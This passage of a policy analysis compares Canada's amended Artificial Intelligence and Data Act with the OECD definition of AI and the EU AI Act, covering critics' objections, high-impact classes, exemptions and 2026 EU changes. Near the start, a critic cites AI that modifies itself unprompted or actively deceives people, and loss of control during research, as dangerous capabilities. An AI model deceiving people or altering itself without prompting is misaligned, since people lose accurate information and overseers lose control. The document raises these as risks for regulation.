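Cabinet could have filled both of these gaps by regulation, but not the one that most concerned AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit group. In *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations*, its director, Tessari L'Allié (2024), called the schedule "a very elegant solution" and preferred it to the fixed categories his group had first proposed. But he wanted it to list dangerous capabilities as well as uses. His examples were AI that modifies itself unprompted or actively deceives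 people, which he considered dangerous whatever its purpose.

Section 36.1 let cabinet add only classes of uses to the list, so Parliament would have had to amend the act to add a capability. The duties for general-purpose systems partly addressed this gap by requiring makers to assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use. But those duties began only when a company put a system on the market. Tessari L'Allié argued that some of the worst risks, including loss of control, arise earlier, during research. The government had excluded that stage so that developers would not have to demonstrate compliance before release.

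Other critics wanted the act to ban some uses outright. Balsillie and colleagues gave facial recognition in public places as an example. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher who signed their package, told the committee that the minister's classes did not include an explicit list of unacceptable systems like the EU's, according to openparliament.ca. AIDA would have allowed listed uses with conditions, so adding facial recognition to the schedule would not have prohibited it.

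### The exemption for government

Unions and civil liberties groups objected most consistently to the government's decision to exempt itself from the Act. The Canadian Labour Congress argued in *The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023) that government runs many of the systems with the greatest impact, in areas such as immigration, benefits and military operations. It wanted AIDA to cover every federal department, agency and Crown corporation, including the security services.

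Balsillie and colleagues drafted an eighth class for AI that assists the Communications Security Establishment, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the armed forces. Because the new class would have had little effect under the act's exemption for defence and intelligence, they also redrafted the exemption so that the act would cover technology these bodies bought from companies.

The government responded that the Charter and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making already bound federal institutions, but the Canadian Association of Professional Employees was not convinced. The Treasury Board Secretariat had reported more than 300 AI projects in 2022, but by January 2024 only 14 algorithmic impact assessments were public. This suggests that the Directive left most federal AI out of public view, though it does not prove that departments were breaking the Directive, since many of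 the projects may not have made decisions about people. The association also asked who would supervise systems that public servants built themselves, which the amendments did not specify.

The Canadian Labour Congress, Sookman and the Chamber all objected to placing the Commissioner's office inside a department whose job was to promote the industry. The amendments gave the Commissioner powers that had belonged to the minister, and required the Commissioner to refuse a ministerial request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the minister would still choose the Commissioner from among the department's senior officials. Sookman (2024) added that the department would both write and enforce the rules, with no right of appeal.

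### One list or separate laws

Sookman objected to more than the wording of the classes. He preferred a "hub and spoke" model, in which existing regulators handle AI in their own fields with some central support. The federal banking regulator knows more about lending than the industry department does, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission knows more about discrimination. He argued that if these regulators lacked technical expertise, the government should build it within them. The Chamber made a similar case in February 2024, citing the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia.

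Sookman overstated one point when he suggested that if Health Canada regulated AI devices poorly, AIDA would move the job to the industry department and prevent the health minister from acting. The motions took no powers away from Health Canada, and they let the Commissioner share information with the health and transport ministers and with financial regulators, and make arrangements to assist them.

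The better argument for a single act is that some listed uses have no specialist regulator. For example, nobody inspects hiring software before an employer buys it. Sectoral regulation works well for banks and medical devices, but it would have left that gap until Parliament or the provinces filled it. Tessari L'Allié considered this delay reason enough to fix AIDA, because he thought Canadians could not wait for another bill.

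After the bill died, Scassa told the committee in the next Parliament that AIDA seemed unlikely to return and that Canada now regulated AI through a mix of existing laws, guidance and standards. Her examples included a trial register of the federal government's AI systems, a guide for public servants on generative AI, and changes to the Red Tape Reduction Act that would allow supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. Much of this was voluntary and hard to find, especially for small companies. She cited a KPMG survey in which 92% of Canadians believed the country had no AI regulation, and she called for a national body to coordinate the rules and hear people's concerns.

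The federal government has continued to address AI through separate measures in 2026. Bill C-34, from June, concerns online safety and chatbots, so it is closest to class 4. Sookman had recommended broadly this approach, in which Parliament would consider online harms in their own bill. The Canadian Labour Congress' *Statement from CLC President Bea Bruske on the federal government's AI strategy* welcomed a broader federal plan for AI and expressed hope that it would protect workers' rights.

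There is also a 2026 privacy bill. Scassa had expected a new privacy bill to include rules on automated decisions by private companies. Such rules would overlap with class 2 (services) and, because biometric data is personal information, with class 3. The overlap with class 1 may be small, because Canada's existing federal privacy law protects employees' data only in federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. A new law with the same limit would not cover most employers.

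Ottawa's consultation on AI transparency does not correspond to any one class on the list. AIDA's transparency rules were also partly general. Section 6 of the amendments would have required operators to tell people they were dealing with an AI system if they might mistake it for a human, whether or not the system was on the list.

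## How far the amendments matched OECD and EU law

The government presented several of its amendments as efforts to align with international norms. In Annex B, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry said businesses had warned about the cost of following different definitions and standards in each country. The amendments drew on the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD had revised that definition earlier in November 2023. The amendments also drew on the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators had not yet finished.

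The EU's institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the final regulation dates from June 2024. Sookman, writing between those dates, thought it risky for a middle-sized country to base its rules on a law that could still change. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), is fairly close to the amended AIDA on what counts as AI and when a company's duties begin, but differs much more on which uses it covers.

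### Three definitions of AI

| | AIDA, 2022 | AIDA as amended | OECD, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Processes data related to human activities through machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm "or another technique" | "using a model, makes inferences" | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Content, decisions, recommendations, predictions | Predictions, recommendations and decisions, among others | Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, among others |
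| Objectives | Absent | Absent | Explicit or implicit |
| Autonomy | At least partial | Absent | Varies between systems |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Absent | Absent | Varies between systems |
| Influence on environments | Absent | Absent | Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments |

Fasken pointed out that the 2022 definition was too wide, because its list of techniques included "another technique", which could have brought in software that few people would call AI. The definition was also too narrow, because it was limited to systems that process data "related to human activities", and a system that reads only temperatures and pressures in a factory might not do so. The amendment removed both the list of techniques and the limit on data.

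It replaced them with inference, which Annex B described as the feature that separates AI from other computing. Roughly, a system infers when it works out an output that nobody wrote into the program. A delivery company's software is inferring when it estimates from past orders how much a customer would pay, but not when it takes $5 off every tenth order, because a programmer wrote that rule. The OECD's explanatory memorandum of March 2024 uses the word both for building a model from data and for using the finished model to produce outputs. It also counts systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, so inference covers more than machine learning. The EU Act uses almost the same definition as the OECD, and its Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

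AIDA had no such exclusion, and it did not define "model". Fasken found it unclear whether the word meant more than "machine learning model", which the amendments did define. The OECD text also requires a system to infer *how* to generate its outputs, while the Canadian text requires only that it make inferences. A hand-written formula for predicting insurance claims is a model in the ordinary sense and arguably makes inferences, but people worked out how it generates its predictions. The amended AIDA may therefore have covered some simple statistical tools that the OECD definition leaves out.

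The four OECD elements missing from the Canadian text probably matter less, because they would exclude few systems that make inferences. The European Parliament (2024) explained most of them in its June 2023 amendments to the EU bill. Autonomy meant at least some independence from human control. Objectives could be stated by people or only implicit. An output influenced its environment even if it only added new information, which nearly every output does. Adaptiveness is optional in the OECD definition because some systems never change after release.

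The amended text also dropped "content" from its examples of output, but the list was open-ended, and section 7 set specific duties for systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Annex B's claim that the new definition would "more closely align" with the OECD's was fair. Fasken slightly overstated the link by describing the definition as taken from the OECD.

### When a company's duties begin

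The 2022 bill regulated the design and development of AI as well as its sale and operation. Section 5.1 narrowed this to systems and models made available in international or interprovincial trade, and to the operation of systems used in such trade. Article 2(8) of the EU Act similarly excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Under both texts, developers would still have to complete assessments and tests before the first release.

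The EU exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying an unfinished triage system on patients. Section 5.1 had no equivalent rule. AIDA would have covered such a trial only if the developer was making the system available, or the hospital was using it, in the course of trade. A free trial at one public hospital might have fallen outside the act, although the patients would have faced the same risks.

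The EU Act also treats a company that builds a system for its own use as a "provider", its term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. AIDA covered such a company less directly, through the operator's duty to ensure that the vendor's steps in section 10 had been carried out.

### When a changed system counts as new

Under sections 8.1 and 10.2, a changed general-purpose or high-impact system became a distinct system, with a new set of duties before release, if the change could create different risks or make the existing safeguards less effective. A high-impact system also became distinct if it moved to a different class of uses, as did a general-purpose system if the change made its public description inaccurate.

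The EU's nearest concept is "substantial modification". AGORA's copy of the act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A provider that retrains a hiring model every month can therefore describe the retraining in advance and avoid a new assessment each time. Sections 8.1 and 10.2 made no allowance for planned changes, and the word "could" set a low threshold. Unless regulations softened these rules, a company that updated its model often might have had to repeat the process for updates that would not require a new assessment in the EU.

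According to Annex B, responsibility would fall on whoever controlled the changes. The motions did this only indirectly, by placing the duties on the person who first made the changed system available. The EU Act is more explicit. McGinley, Brennan and colleagues explain in *Is your AI system high-risk?* that Article 25 gives a provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts their own name on it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

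AIDA left open whose intention determines a system's "intended use". Under EU law, it is the provider's, judged from its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for sorting job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system.

### Accountability frameworks and general-purpose systems

Annex B compared the written accountability framework in section 12 to the EU's quality management system. The two are partly similar. Article 17 of the EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and several other matters, including a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Section 12 required fewer elements and left further detail to regulations, but it also applied to companies that ran high-impact systems and to general-purpose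 systems.

AIDA departed further from EU law in its treatment of general-purpose systems, and Sookman was right to call the differences major. He pointed out that the EU reserved its heaviest duties for models posing systemic risk, at first those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. AIDA applied the same duties to every general-purpose system, including an assessment by an outside party before release. The EU Act also has no counterpart to AIDA's section 9, which placed duties directly on the maker of any machine learning model offered for a high-impact system.

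### The seven classes beside Annex III

Annex III is the EU Act's list of high-risk uses, grouped into eight areas.

| Field | AIDA's schedule | Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Determinations such as hiring, pay and dismissal | Hiring, promotion and dismissal, plus some task allocation and monitoring |
| Services | Access, type, cost or priority of any service to an individual | Public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
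| Biometrics | Identification, behaviour and state of mind | Remote identification, sensitive categories and emotions |
| Online content | Moderation and ranking | None |
| Health care | All uses except those of medical devices | Eligibility for public care, emergency triage |
| Courts | Determinations about individual parties | Analysis of facts and law, including in alternative dispute resolution |
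| Policing | Any help with law enforcement | Five uses, such as evaluating evidence |
| Education | No separate class | Admission, grading, level of study, exam monitoring |
| Critical infrastructure | None | Safety components in traffic, utilities and digital infrastructure |
| Migration | No separate class | Lie detection, risk assessment, applications, identification |
| Elections | None | Systems meant to influence votes |

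AIDA's classes describe whole activities, while Annex III mostly lists particular uses within an area. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the list of uses exhaustive. Software that forecasts where burglaries will happen would fall within class 7 but does not obviously fit any of the EU's five policing uses, which concern particular people or pieces of evidence.

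Some of AIDA's gaps are smaller than they appear in the table. Its class for services would probably cover university admissions, and its class for courts and administrative bodies could cover some immigration hearings. No class covered power grids or election campaigning. Annex III covers software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or monitors their performance, so it partly addresses the Canadian unions' complaint about AI that manages people without hiring or firing them.

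The EU has a second route to high-risk status that AIDA lacked. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment, as many medical devices do. A program that finds tumours in scans would usually have to meet both the EU's device rules and its AI rules, whereas AIDA left such programs to Health Canada.

The two texts also differ on how the list can change. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and its risk at least equals that of the uses listed. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower overall protection. Section 36.1 of AIDA gave cabinet factors to consider but set no such conditions. Canadian critics who wanted firmer limits on cabinet could have pointed to the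 EU text as a model, although the same limits would make it harder to respond to a danger in a new field.

### What happened to recommender systems

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce had argued that no other jurisdiction classed the ranking of online content as high-impact. No law in force did so, but the European Parliament had voted for one that would, five months before the Canadian amendments. Its Amendment 740 would have expanded Annex III, the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, to include the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend material posted by users.

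Negotiators dropped the proposal. The last area of the enacted Annex III, on justice and democratic processes, covers only courts, dispute resolution and attempts to influence votes. Class 4 would have gone further than even Parliament's text, because it also covered moderation and search engines and had no size threshold.

In the EU, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommender systems pose to society. Canada had no equivalent law, so it had more reason than the EU to address those risks in an AI statute, though this does not explain why it included small forums.

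### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the EU Act exempts some systems that fall within Annex III but pose no significant risk of harm. A provider can use the exemption if its system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents in fixed folders
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
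- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching records

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Providers that rely on the exemption must document their reasons and register the system.

The European Commission's draft gives the example of a writing assistant that polishes managers' promotion reports after the managers have decided the ratings. The assistant falls within Annex III but is exempt because it does not affect the outcome. Under AIDA, a product sold for this purpose would probably be high-impact, since it is used "in matters relating to" promotion. A tool that ranks résumés could not qualify for the EU exemption, because ranking applicants means evaluating them.

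This approach avoids some of the problems with the threshold of harm that Sookman and Cohere wanted. Under the draft guidelines, a system that meets one of the four conditions faces no separate test of how much harm it might do. A vendor has to examine what its product does in the decision, which is easier to check than a prediction of harm. Adding a human reviewer is also not enough to take a system off the list under the guidelines, though the Chamber had proposed that it should be for employment systems. Cabinet could have created exemptions based on similar conditions by varying AIDA's classes, but nothing in the amendments required it to.

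### Uses that the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU Act prohibits some practices outright, including harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need prior authorization.

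The Canadian amendments had no such bans, as Christelle Tessono had told the committee. The difference could matter in an ordinary workplace such as a call centre. McGinley and colleagues report that a call centre's system for inferring customers' emotions from their voices is high-risk in the EU. Using AI to infer the emotions of the centre's staff is illegal there, except for medical or safety reasons. AIDA would have put both systems in class 3 and allowed them, subject to the usual duties.

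Under AIDA, the minister could order a company to stop using a system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm. Section 39 made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly supply AI likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred. Both provisions depended on the facts of the case, so neither would have banned a whole practice in advance.

Tessono also said, according to openparliament.ca, that the EU would regulate some systems that Canada left out. This is true of election tools and power grids, but Canada would regulate content moderation and most private services, which the EU left out.

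### A personalized delivery price under both texts

Suppose a company with customers in several provinces builds an app that uses AI to set each customer's delivery fee. The fee depends on distance, but also on past orders, neighbourhood and how often the customer has accepted a high price.

Under AIDA, the delivery-pricing system would be high-impact because item 2(b) of the schedule covers determining the "cost of services to be provided to an individual", and delivery is a service. Because the company built the system for itself, it would be an operator and would also have to make sure that the vendor's duties in section 10 are met. It would have to test whether the model charges more in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to one ethnic group, and whether distance or another legitimate cost explains the gap. It would also have to publish a description of how it uses the system.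 The class would not cover the prices of the goods in the customer's basket, because they are not the cost of a service.

Under the EU Act, the pricing system is not high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers essential services, but its only entry on pricing concerns life and health insurance. The company therefore does not need the Article 6(3) exemption. The Act's ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty could apply in an extreme case, but only if the system had the aim or effect of distorting their behaviour in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. EU consumer law requires online traders to tell customers when they have used automated decisions to personalize a price.

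EU law, by contrast, covers the couriers more clearly than AIDA does. According to McGinley and colleagues, the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a ride-hailing platform that sets drivers' pay from their acceptance rates, customer reviews and completion times. Annex III expressly extends to self-employed workers. AIDA's class 1 covers remuneration only "in respect of employment", so a company could argue that it does not apply to independent couriers.

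A business that had complied with the EU Act would therefore still have had new work to do in Canada on its delivery fees, but it could have used one inventory of its AI systems for both laws because their definitions of AI were nearly the same.

### EU changes in 2026

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. Its web page introducing the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they include many worked examples, whereas AIDA's Annex B gave only brief ones. They also say that a provider that markets a system for almost any purpose cannot keep it out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service.

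The delay contributed to a postponement of the rules themselves. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

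Under the same text, features meant only for convenience or efficiency are not safety functions, which narrows the EU's product rules. The Commission can also limit particular AI duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. This brings the EU somewhat closer to AIDA's treatment of medical devices, though AIDA excluded their uses from the list altogether.

The EU has moved further from the Canadian proposal by amending its law to prohibit AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. AIDA's schedule had no class for image generators, but the duties for general-purpose systems would have covered those that were versatile enough.

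Because of the postponement, AIDA's rules could also have applied months before the EU's duties for Annex III systems. ISED had expected AIDA's first regulations to apply two years after the bill passed. If Parliament had passed it in early 2025, Canadian companies would have faced binding rules in early 2027.
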